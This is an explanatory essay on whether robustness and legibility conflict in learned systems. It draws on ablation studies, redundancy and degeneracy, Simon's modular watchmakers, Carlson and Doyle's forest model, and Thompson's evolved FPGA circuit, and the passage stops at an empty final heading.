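# Is there a real trade-off between robustness and legibility in learned systems?

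## What robustness and legibility mean, and how they can conflict

A learned system gets its internal structure from trial and selection, or from many small automatic corrections, rather than from a designer's plan. Natural selection produced living cells and brains this way. An algorithm trains an artificial neural network by adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Engineers have also evolved electronic circuits and computer programs by breeding from the variants that scored best. Many of these systems keep working after damage that would stop a conventional machine, and many are very hard to understand. If the same features cause both, then making a system easier for outsiders to inspect means giving up some of its ability to survive faults, and vice versa.

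Robustness means keeping a function under a stated disturbance. Ay and Krakauer (2007), in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, point out that if we measured only change after damage, an inert system would count as robust even though it had no function to lose. Their measure therefore also includes what the parts contributed before the damage.

A system is legible to the extent that a person with specified tools can describe what its parts do and predict its behaviour from that description. It is auditable if it is legible enough for an outsider to check a claim about it, such as that a certain failure cannot occur.

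### Four kinds of robustness

Four kinds of disturbance come up repeatedly in work on learned systems, and a system can withstand any one of them yet fail under another. Damage affects the parts of a finished system, as when a cell dies or a weight sticks at zero. Mutation changes the stored description from which the system grows or runs, such as a genome or a program's text. Changed surroundings include heat, a new food source or a blurred camera. Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, often too slightly for a person to notice.

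Damage and mutation are easy to confuse because biologists often study damage by deleting genes. A person can live with one kidney, for example, so the body is robust to the loss of the other. But both kidneys grow from the same genome, so having a second one doesn't protect against an inherited mutation like the one behind polycystic kidney disease, which usually fills both kidneys with cysts.

Systems that are robust to changes in their environment may not be robust to mutation, although the evidence is mixed. In *Effect of random and hub gene disruptions on environmental and mutational robustness*, Cooper, Morby and colleagues (2006) disabled single genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, choosing either random genes or "hubs" that regulate many others. They grew the twelve resulting strains in fifteen stressful environments, and separately added thirty further mutations to each strain, one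 at a time. Strains with a random gene disabled held up better across the environments than strains with a disabled hub, but slightly worse against further mutation. Across individual strains, the two kinds of robustness were negatively correlated (-0.41), but the correlation was statistically significant only when one outlier was left out. In *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, Lehner (2010) found a positive correlation. Across 4,656 gene deletions, strains that grew badly in many environments also tended to be severely impaired by many second mutations, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Lehner's result deserves more weight because it rests on far more data, but a correlation of that size is still compatible with many genes mattering a good deal for one kind of robustness and little for the other.

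For image classifiers, robustness to changed surroundings and robustness to adversarial inputs differ partly by definition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines both. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Robustness to corruptions such as blur is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c weighted by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over every small change δ within a fixed budget, so a classifier can do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

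Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether these two kinds of robustness go together and concluded that they are independent. Their score divides accuracy on disturbed images by accuracy on clean ones. An ordinary network scored 0.81 under one common type of noise, and adding noisy images to its training raised that to 0.98. The gain carried over to other types of noise, and training on one blur helped with other blurs. They saw no such overlap among the remaining disturbances they tested, which included rotation and loss of contrast, so "changed surroundings" covers a set of only loosely related disturbances.

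Networks that tolerate internal damage don't always resist adversarial inputs, and vice versa. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) observes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults while tiny changes to their inputs defeat them. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small network that reads handwritten digits on adversarial images, which made it resist such images. When they set growing shares of its weights to zero, its accuracy fell sooner than that of a normally trained network, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights were gone. The size of the effect is very uncertain. With 40% of weights at zero, accuracy on clean images averaged 70%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 31 percentage points.

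### Four measures of legibility

Most attempts to read a learned system use ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part to see what changes. Geneticists call this a knockout. In a neural network, the experimenter can overwrite a part's activity with zero, with its average value, or with the value it would take on a different input, and these choices can give different results. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that zero is often a poor choice, since a part may never take that value in normal operation.

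Researchers use ablation to look for circuits in a neural network. A circuit is the subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out three standards for judging a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. It is complete if it includes everything that matters to the behaviour, so that removing it from the network destroys the behaviour. It is sparse if it is small.

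One measure of legibility, based on sparsity, is the size of the smallest set of parts that is sufficient for a function, since a person can follow ten parts more easily than ten thousand. That size depends on the task and on how much error the experimenter will accept, and a circuit reported as the smallest may be one of several. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) used a walking simulator based on a connectome, a map of a nervous system's wiring. It confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons was sufficient for simulated walking, and that no subset of it with 146 or 147 neurons was. When the permitted error was doubled, other sets of 148 and 149 neurons were also sufficient. When only the task was changed, the best sets found had 155 and 149 neurons and shared just 3 of 11 searchable neurons (those outside the fixed inputs and motor outputs).

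Another measure of legibility is whether each part has one nameable role. Mueller examined how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a list of numbers. He used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into simpler components, then labelled them by hand. Early components responded to particular numbers, later ones to sequences of numbers, and even later ones to increasing sequences. Such labels help make an explanation that a person can follow. This measure can fail under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated jobs.

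A list of single ablations fully accounts for what a network's parts contribute only if the effects add up for every combination of parts. Suppose that removing one part lowers accuracy by two points and removing another lowers it by three. If the effects add up, removing both lowers accuracy by five points. The list would be misleading if removing both lowered it by forty.

The last measure is whether a simpler model predicts the system's behaviour. For example, the rule "the heating comes on below 19 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour well without anyone having to look inside it. The simpler model can be a rule, a formula or a short program, and the fair test is its accuracy on situations that were not used to build it. It may not describe any of the system's internal parts, and it can fail without warning in conditions outside the tested range.

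### Redundancy and degeneracy

Redundancy means having several identical or near-identical parts that do the same job. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means having structurally different parts that can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates both with boats. Two engines on a boat are redundant, whereas sails and oars are degenerate because either can move the boat but a calm disables only the sails.

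Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, call parts purely redundant if their functions are identical in every context, and degenerate if their functions match in some contexts and differ in others. They also describe how degenerate parts can back each other up indirectly. Suppose one part can do jobs X and Y and another can do Y and Z. If the system runs short of Z, the second part can move from Y to Z and the first can move from X to Y. Spare capacity for X has then covered a shortage of Z, although no single part can do both. In their simulations of proteins, degenerate systems coped better with changed surroundings than purely redundant ones did, and the gap grew with the size of the change. Such systems can be hard for a person to read, because the backup for a function may be a chain of parts, some of which never perform that function.

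Paclet and Duprat (2026) argue in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that an observer cannot tell redundancy from degeneracy by watching a system in one setting. The observer has to change the conditions and see whether the parts diverge. They cite an experiment in which two neural circuits from the crab's stomach produced the same output at baseline, diverged under one disturbance and stayed indistinguishable under another. Authors also use the two terms differently. Paclet and Duprat define both purely by effects on the output, regardless of whether the parts are physically alike.

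### Two copies and an OR gate

A very small system shows how robustness and legibility can conflict. Its input is either 0 or 1. Two identical parts each copy the input and send their copies to an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. The system's function is to pass the input through unchanged. Ablating a part fixes its output at 0.

Let D be the damage from an ablation, where 0 means the system still works and 1 means it has lost its function. With nothing ablated, D(none) = 0. If either copy is ablated alone, the other still delivers the signal, so D(first) = D(second) = 0. Ablating both at once leaves the output stuck at 0, so D(both) = 1. An experimenter who ablates one copy at a time would conclude that neither does anything.

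The interaction term measures how far the joint damage departs from the sum of the single damages:

D(none) + D(both) - D(first) - D(second) = 0 + 1 - 0 - 0 = 1

Mahdavi and colleagues use the same formula for pairs of neurons. A positive value means that removing both neurons does more harm than the two single removals added together, and zero means that it does the same amount. A negative value means that it does less, because losing one neuron already causes most of the harm.

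The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, is the average extra damage caused by removing a part, taken over every possible order of removing the parts. If the first copy is removed first, its removal adds 0 damage and the removal of the second adds 1. In the other order, the numbers swap. Each copy therefore gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, which corrects the false impression that neither matters.

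However, the Shapley value does not show that the parts are backups. Chen and colleagues analyse language-model circuits as combinations of OR gates, AND gates and adders. With an AND gate in the toy system, both copies must work. With an adder, each copy supplies half of the output, and D is the share of the output lost.

| How the copies combine | D(first) | D(second) | D(both) | Interaction term | Shapley value of each copy |
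|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Adder | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so they cannot distinguish a spare part from an indispensable one. The single-ablation damages differ between rows, but both are zero in the OR row, as they would also be if both parts were useless. Ruling that out requires the joint ablation, which enters the interaction term.

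The OR system is legible by most measures. The smallest sufficient set has size one, because either copy is enough by itself. Each copy has a nameable role, and modelling the undamaged system as a plain wire predicts its behaviour perfectly. Only the additivity of ablation effects fails, but this matters to an auditor. An auditor who finds one copy, confirms that it is sufficient and stops there has a faithful and very sparse circuit, but would wrongly conclude that cutting it switches the behaviour off. Someone with the wiring diagram would see both copies at once. The conflict is therefore between robustness to damage and legibility to someone who relies on single ablations.

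The robustness is also narrow. If one copy sticks at 1 instead of 0, the OR gate outputs 1 whatever the input, so the circuit no longer computes the function. Three copies with a majority vote would survive one copy sticking at either value. Duplication also doesn't protect against a misleading input, because both copies receive it.

Finding such a pair by brute force can take many ablations. A system of 1,000 parts needs only 1,000 single ablations, but it has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and finding a function with three copies would mean searching more than 166 million triples. Random sampling helps little when the pairs that matter are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues tried 24 random pairs of neurons in the walking circuit, and every pair had an interaction term of exactly zero, even though the circuit contains a pair with a term of -0.89.

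Some search methods need fewer tests, so an experimenter may not have to check all 499,500 pairs. One method starts from a run in which every part carries the wrong signal and restores the parts one at a time. In the OR system, restoring either copy brings the function back, so two tests reveal both. Chen and colleagues show that this method finds OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, while ordinary ablation does the opposite, and they combine the two.

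The toy example shows how a conflict can arise, but not how often it does. Biologists and AI researchers have both found real backups that single ablations missed or understated. But Mueller, who described the problem for neural networks in detail, thought in 2024 that several causes of one effect in a network would usually be additive, so ablating any one of them would reveal its effect. Mueller also knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where parts duplicated each other as fully as the two copies in the toy example. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported OR gates in language models and found that they typically link backup paths for the same function.

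## Three answers to the question, and where they part

Whether learned systems typically have conflicts like the one in the two-copy circuit depends on what usually makes these systems robust. There are three main answers. On the opacity view, the machinery that protects a system also makes it hard to understand. On the clarity view, robust systems tend to have a structure that people can follow. On the budget view, neither property harms the other directly, but each uses up parts and performance, so they conflict only when these are scarce. Much of the work behind these views is about other subjects, such as forest fires and the speed of evolution, so its implications for legibility are partly inferred.

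### The opacity view: robustness makes systems opaque

The opacity view starts from the observation that basic functions need little machinery. A Boeing 777 has about 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. If engineers removed nearly all of those modules, the aircraft would have about the same lift, weight and cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but it would lack the control systems it needs in real flight. The bacterium *E. coli* has around 4,000 genes, and by 2002 biologists had classified fewer than 300 as essential, meaning the cell cannot survive in the laboratory without them. Many of the others probably help it cope with harsher conditions. Holders of the opacity view infer that most of the internal complexity of organisms and advanced machines protects against disturbances, and that people hardly notice this protection in normal operation.

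On this account, spare copies add only a little complexity. Most of it comes from feedback, in which a controller measures an output and corrects it. Let y be the output, r its target, d an outside disturbance and a the controller's contribution:

y = a + d

Suppose a changes at the rate g(r - y), where g is positive. The controller stops adjusting only when y = r, so the output settles at the target whatever the values of d and g.

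Suppose an experimenter ablates the controller by freezing a at its usual value. As long as d stays the same, nothing happens, because a already has the right value. If d rises by 5, the output of the frozen system rises by 5 and stays there, whereas the intact system returns to its target. The controller therefore looks useless when d is constant, even though it has no backup. Setting a to zero would usually show that the controller contributes something, but not that it cancels disturbances.

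Feedback also tends to create a need for more feedback. Real controllers respond with some lag, and for a broad class of them control theorists have proved that

∫ log S(ω) dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards, and S(ω) is the factor by which the feedback scales a disturbance of frequency ω. When S is below 1 the disturbance shrinks and the logarithm is negative. A controller that damps slow disturbances must therefore amplify some faster ones. Engineers can try to put the amplification where disturbances are rare, or they can add further controls, which have weaknesses of their own. Something similar happens in the body. Its carefully regulated interior also suits parasites, so it needs an immune system, and failures in the regulation of the immune system cause autoimmune disease.

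Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, give a simple model of how robustness to expected disturbances can bring fragility to unexpected ones. "Highly optimized tolerance" is their name for what happens when design or natural selection tunes a system for high performance in the face of a known hazard. Their example is a forest on a grid of 32 × 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds one tree. A spark lands somewhere, more often in some places than others. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the average share of sites that still have trees afterwards:

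yield = share of sites planted - average share burnt

If trees stand at random, the yield rises with density only up to a critical point, where clusters begin to connect across the grid. Beyond that point, the yield falls towards zero. Carlson and Doyle instead added one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This produced compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. The yield passed 0.9, at a density far above the critical point.

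A simplified case shows how fragile such a layout can be. Suppose every site has a tree and sparks are equally likely everywhere. Any spark burns the whole forest, so the yield is 0. Clearing one column of 32 trees near the middle leaves blocks of 480 and 512 trees. The average share burnt is (480² + 512²)/1,024² = 0.47, and the share planted is 992/1,024 = 0.97, so the yield is 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50. If a single tree grows back in the gap, it joins the two blocks into one cluster of 993 trees, and the yield falls to 0.03.

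Carlson and Doyle argue that this kind of complexity is easy to overlook because a well-designed system often behaves simply and predictably. Even scientifically trained people then underestimate how much the design determines what the system is sensitive to, and it is hard to tell in advance which details matter.

The forest is fairly legible, though. Anyone with a map can see the firebreaks and could guess from the sizes of the blocks where sparks are common. Carlson and Doyle think that a coarse description may predict such systems better than a detailed one, if it captures the special elements well. Their model is therefore better evidence that robustness hides a system's weak points than that it hides how the system works.

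A more direct argument for the opacity view is that when a system has backups, ablating a part doesn't reliably reveal its role, as the two-copy circuit showed. If other parts also change their activity after a loss, the experimenter is studying a reorganised system rather than the original minus one part. This argument is sound, but it applies only to robustness to damage and only to investigation by single ablations.

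### The clarity view: robustness makes systems clearer

Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems tend to consist of stable subsystems, which contain smaller subsystems, and that this structure also allows people to understand them. He illustrated the advantage of stable subsystems with two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers often telephone, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

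Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he completes 1,000 steps without interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, but each takes only ten steps, so his chance of finishing one without interruption is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Simon estimated the difference in speed by multiplying three ratios. Tempus completes only 1/111 as many assemblies as Hora, but he loses about 20 times as much work to each interruption (100 steps against 5) and needs roughly 20,000 times as many attempts to finish each assembly.

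1/111 × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 3,600

Simon rounded this to "about four thousand", and *Artificial Organisations* (2026) still repeats that figure.

The exact figure is about half as large. Growney (1982), in *Planning for Interruptions*, considered a job with s stable subtasks, each of which needs U steps in a row, where p is the chance of interruption at each step. The expected number of steps is

T = (s/p) × (1/(1 - p)^U - 1)

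The term 1/(1 - p)^U is the average number of attempts it takes to finish a subtask. All but one of these attempts end in an interruption, and interruptions come 1/p steps apart on average. For Tempus, s = 1 and U = 1,000, which gives about 2,316,000 steps. For Hora, s = 111 and U = 10, which gives 1,174. Tempus is therefore nearly 2,000 times slower. Simon's estimate of this ratio is too high because it counts five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten run to the full ten steps.

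Simon warned against taking the number seriously for biology. He concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so most of the complex systems that have had time to evolve will be hierarchies.

The link to legibility comes from what Simon called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, parts within a subsystem interact much more strongly than parts in different subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms may still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout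 the building.

This can save a great deal of work for someone trying to understand a system. If Hora's watch were perfectly hierarchical, an investigator could look only at the 45 pairs within each of its 111 assemblies, or 4,995 pairs in total. That is a hundredth of the 499,500 pairs possible among 1,000 parts. The same structure can limit damage, because trouble inside one subsystem spreads only slowly to the others. Simon mentions the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up after his death into some of the large political units he had built it from.

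Hora's method protects a watch while he is building it, but his finished watch has no spare parts and may stop just as easily as Tempus's if a wheel breaks. The example therefore shows robustness to interrupted construction, and the claim that modular systems are also robust to damage once complete needs separate evidence. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) reports only that people believe nested modules improve both robustness and the ability to evolve.

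Simon also saw that the world may look more hierarchical than it is, because people may fail to notice or understand any important complex systems that are not hierarchical. He thought that evolution's preference for hierarchy was "at least half the truth". Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a later reprint of Simon's paper, called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the hierarchy have nonlinear effects, and one that looks minor may have large consequences that are hard to predict. If so, the investigator who checks only 4,995 pairs could miss the most important connections.

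Another argument for the clarity view comes from research on adversarial inputs to image classifiers. Researchers often study these networks with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some have trained networks so that their maps pick out specific features more clearly, and found that the networks also became harder to fool. The connection seems to run both ways, since training on adversarial images has also tended to give networks clearer maps.

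One possible explanation is that the same patterns make a network both easy to fool and hard to read. A network can learn faint patterns that help predict the right label but mean nothing to a person. An attacker can change these patterns without visibly changing the image, and a person studying the network cannot say what they are. A network that relied less on them would be both harder to fool and easier to read. Alternatively, the training methods may restrict what a network can learn, and this restriction may improve robustness and legibility for separate reasons. The two would go together in either case, but only the first explanation gives a reason to expect this under other training methods.

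Most of this evidence is about vision, and a clear saliency map falls far short of explaining what each part of a network does. A network that ignores the faint patterns may also do worse on ordinary images, because those patterns were useful. One could therefore accept this whole argument and still conclude that robustness and legibility both compete with performance.

### The budget view: robustness and legibility compete for parts

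The budget view can be put as an inequality. Let m be the smallest number of parts that can carry out a function, in the most compact layout available. Let c be the number of copies needed for robustness to damage. Let k be the layout overhead, meaning the number of parts that a readable layout uses for each part in the compact one. If N parts are available, a system can be both robust and legible only if

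c × k × m ≤ N

Suppose the function needs at least 20 parts, robustness requires three copies, and a readable layout takes three times as many parts as a compact one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Design | Copies | Layout overhead | Parts needed | Fits in 120 parts? | Fits in 240 parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, no spares | 1 | 1 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Robust but compact | 3 | 1 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
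| Readable, no spares | 1 | 3 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Readable, one spare | 2 | 3 | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Robust and readable | 3 | 3 | 180 | No | Yes |

With 120 parts, the designer has to give up either a copy or some readability. With 240, the designer can keep both and has 60 parts left over. The trade-off in the smaller system is real, but it comes from the shortage of parts. Someone who studied only small systems could mistake it for a general law.

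Copies fairly clearly require extra parts, but it is less obvious that legibility does too. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, describe what engineers give up to keep electronic circuits manageable. Designers usually split a problem into modules that interact as little as possible, so that they can work on one at a time. In digital design they also treat each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. A real transistor passes through intermediate states while it switches, so designers have to stop these states from affecting the result. They often use a global clock, a regular signal that gives each part time to settle before others use its output.

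The on-off model is accurate only because the designers have suppressed the behaviour it leaves out. Artificial evolution doesn't need such a model because it selects circuits by how well the real hardware performs, so it can use properties that a designer would have suppressed. Thompson and colleagues evolved a robot controller with just 32 bits of memory and a few other storage elements, and they credit its efficiency partly to removing constraints on its timing. This supports the idea that a readable layout makes a circuit less efficient, but it doesn't show by how much in general. A threefold overhead may be far too high or too low for other systems.

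Simon's watchmakers also fit the budget view. Without interruptions, Hora needs 1,110 steps to build a watch and Tempus needs 1,000, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies. The extra 11% is worthwhile only if interruptions are common enough. By Growney's formula, Tempus is faster if the chance of interruption is below about 1 in 4,800 per step.

The formula leaves out the effort of designing good subassemblies, which Growney treats separately. Consider a job that takes 100 units of time, with a 5% chance of interruption in each unit. If every additional subtask requires 0.1 units of planning, the best plan has fifty subtasks. If it requires 10 units, the best equal division into whole units has five. Selection for robustness could therefore produce many modules in one system and hardly any in another, depending on how much effort each additional module requires.

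The scarce resource can be performance instead of parts. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, a planter could protect against flaws in the firebreaks or against several sparks at once, but only by accepting a lower yield. For living things, the scarce resource is often energy. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) argues that nature favours sparse networks of nested modules because they balance the energy costs of redundancy, error correction and maintenance well.

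If De Domenico is right, a tight budget can sometimes make a system clearer. The genome's limited size may have a similar effect. By De Domenico's estimate, a full list of the roughly 10^14 connections in a human brain would take about 1.3 × 10^16 bits, but the human genome can hold only about 6 × 10^9. It therefore can't specify each connection and has to encode rules for how neurons form them. Such rules can produce repeated patterns, which are easier to describe than arbitrary wiring, although chance and the environment also affect the result. So a system may become more regular when its description has to be short, even though a shortage of parts may push it towards giving each part several jobs.

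The inequality is also too simple because robustness doesn't always require whole copies. One spare may be able to stand in for any of several parts, and feedback can protect a function without any copies. Nor does legibility always take up parts, since an accurate wiring diagram takes up none. These complications make it hard to determine a real system's budget, and there is a risk of explaining every result after the fact by supposing that parts were scarce or plentiful. Testing the budget view requires varying the number of parts while keeping the task and the required robustness the same.

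### Where the three views disagree

The three views are partly about different disturbances. The opacity view deals mainly with damage and changed surroundings, the clarity view draws on interrupted construction and adversarial inputs, and the inequality above is about damage. So each could be right about some systems, but their predictions conflict on four points.

| Crux | Opacity view | Clarity view | Budget view |
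|---|---|---|---|
| Are opaque systems the robust ones? | Yes, in general | No, the clearer systems are usually more robust | Only when parts or performance are scarce |
| What does redundancy defeat? | Most kinds of analysis | Only analysis of one part at a time | Only analysis of one part at a time, but better analysis costs more |
| Does removing redundancy buy legibility? | Yes, and it costs robustness | Very little | Only if the freed parts go towards a clearer layout |
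| Does pressure for robustness make internals simpler? | No, it adds protective layers | Yes | Only if the system gives up some performance |

**Are opaque systems the robust ones?** Thompson and colleagues give a reason to expect evolved circuits to tolerate faults. Mutation keeps pushing members of an evolving population away from the best design found so far. If nearly every change ruins that design, the population tends to drift towards designs that are slightly worse but less sensitive to change. If each bit of the genome determines whether two components are connected, a mutation has the same effect on the circuit as a broken or accidental connection, so a circuit that is robust to mutation is also robust to that kind of damage. In simulations with some settings, evolved designs were on average 10% less sensitive to single mutations than equivalent designs found by exhaustive search.

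This mechanism doesn't require the circuit to be hard to read. Even if an evolved circuit, such as the one Thompson later evolved to tell two tones apart, turned out to be both opaque and robust, evolution could have produced the two properties separately. Evidence for the opacity view would have to show that robustness rises with opacity across circuits that do the same job. An opaque, fragile circuit would count against the view and suggest that a search for performance alone can make a system unreadable.

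**Does redundancy defeat all analysis, or only analysis of one part at a time?** This disagreement is largely about how many tests an investigator needs. Blind search soon becomes impractical when backups are scattered among 1,000 parts. But if the parts form 100 modules of ten, and whole modules back each other up, the investigator has only 4,950 pairs of modules to test.

The clarity view is much more plausible in the second case, if the investigator can find the modules. That may be difficult, since Thompson and colleagues warn that modules in evolved circuits could look radically different from those a designer would choose. The opacity view would gain support if investigators kept finding new backups even with joint ablations and good search methods. If such methods soon uncovered all the backups that mattered, redundancy would only make more work for the investigator.

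**Does removing redundancy make a system more legible?** Repetition can make a system easier to describe. Simon shows this with a square of 64 letters that contains repeated small blocks. He describes the whole square with 35 symbols by naming the blocks and saying where they go. Similarly, a person who understands one of three identical copies needs only a few more words to describe the other two. Removing those two would save parts but hardly make the system easier to understand.

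Degenerate parts are different, because each has its own structure and its own set of jobs. Removing some of them could make a system simpler, but it could also leave each remaining part with more jobs. A smaller network therefore isn't necessarily easier to read, so experiments on pruning, or on language models trained with most of their weights at zero, need to measure legibility and robustness separately. The strongest support for the opacity view would be pruned or sparse networks that were easier to read and less able to survive damage.

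Whether pressure for robustness makes a system's internals simpler may depend on the disturbance. A machine that has to work in changing surroundings needs sensors and controllers that it could do without in a laboratory, so this kind of robustness often requires more parts. An image classifier under adversarial attack may instead do better by ignoring faint patterns, and the clearer saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are consistent with that. But a network that ignores faint patterns could still be complicated inside.

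A fair comparison would use networks of equal size and equal accuracy on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, a network might look simpler just because it does less. If robust networks were easier to read only when they were also less accurate, the result would favour the budget view over the clarity view. If they were still easier to read at equal size and accuracy, the budget view could not easily explain why.

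## Were the opaque evolved circuits robust? Experiments on FPGA chips

If robustness makes evolved systems opaque, then among circuits that do the same job, the hardest to understand should be the most robust. Few experiments allow that comparison. The best known are by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, who evolved circuits directly on FPGA chips in the 1990s. One of these circuits, evolved for performance alone, was extremely hard to understand and fragile. Thompson and Paul Layzell later evolved another for the same task, but required it to work in varied conditions. It was much more robust, and ordinary engineering software could predict its behaviour.

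### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its user can rewire by loading new settings. These settings are bits, stored in memory on the chip, that determine what each of its small cells computes and where the cell's inputs come from. Thompson's chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a 64 × 64 array of cells. Each cell could combine two inputs by any logical rule, such as AND or OR, and exchange signals with its four neighbours. No setting could damage the chip, so an algorithm could safely try settings at random.

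Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), used a 10 × 10 corner of this chip, configured by 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. The input was a square wave, a signal that jumps between two voltages, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

A circuit with a clock could easily tell the two tones apart by counting ticks during each wave, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 such cells could not distinguish the tones.

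The evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. Apart from a small calibration, the score was proportional to

|V₁ − V₁₀|

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the average output voltages during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents that it chose with a bias towards high scores, and it flipped 2.7 bits in each on average. The score took no account of how a circuit worked inside. It did reward very small improvements, and this mattered: earlier attempts failed when the score registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1.

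The best circuit in the starting population output a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the output contained waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 3,500, the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the experiment after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

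### The 32-cell core

Thompson then looked for the circuit's functional core, the parts that must stay intact for it to work. He traced the wiring back from the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to it. He also used a program that repeatedly picked a cell at random, clamped the result of its logic at 0 or 1, and kept the clamp if the score did not fall. The program could clamp 68 cells at the same time without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left a core of 32.

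The automatic search missed some cells that affected performance. Clamping any one of several cells near a corner lowered the score too little for the test to detect, but the loss was obvious once the program had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. The cells need not have been backups for one another, because small losses can add up. Single ablations can therefore mislead an experimenter even when their effects are additive, if each effect is smaller than the noise.

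Some cells in the core had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely damaged performance even though no other cell used the result of its logic. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. They became the famous part of the experiment. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), for example, retells it as a case of parts that look unnecessary but turn out to be essential.

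The small core makes the circuit somewhat robust to damage, because a fault that froze the logic of one randomly chosen cell would miss the core about two times in three. The other 68 cells were idle and did not protect the core, so any design that used only 32 of the 100 cells would have the same advantage. Thompson thought mutation might have favoured a small core because it offers harmful mutations fewer targets.

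### Fragile in changed surroundings

With the chip at about 31°C, the output stayed at 5 volts for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, and it flickered at frequencies in between. The two target tones were therefore well outside this intermediate range, and the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures to which the population had been exposed during evolution.

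Outside that range it began to fail. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, which moved the changeover to higher frequencies, and the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening brought the chip down to 23.5°C, which moved the changeover to lower frequencies, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. An ordinary digital circuit usually behaves the same at all temperatures until it nears its limits, where it fails abruptly. The evolved circuit had no time reference except the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

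The circuit also depended on the specific part of the chip it used. When Thompson loaded it into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

The population tolerated the move better than its best circuit did. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the adapted population back to the original region, its best circuit again lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly. This kind of robustness is useful, but it complicates auditing because the replacement is a different circuit, and an analysis of the old one may not apply to it.

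### How much of it people understand

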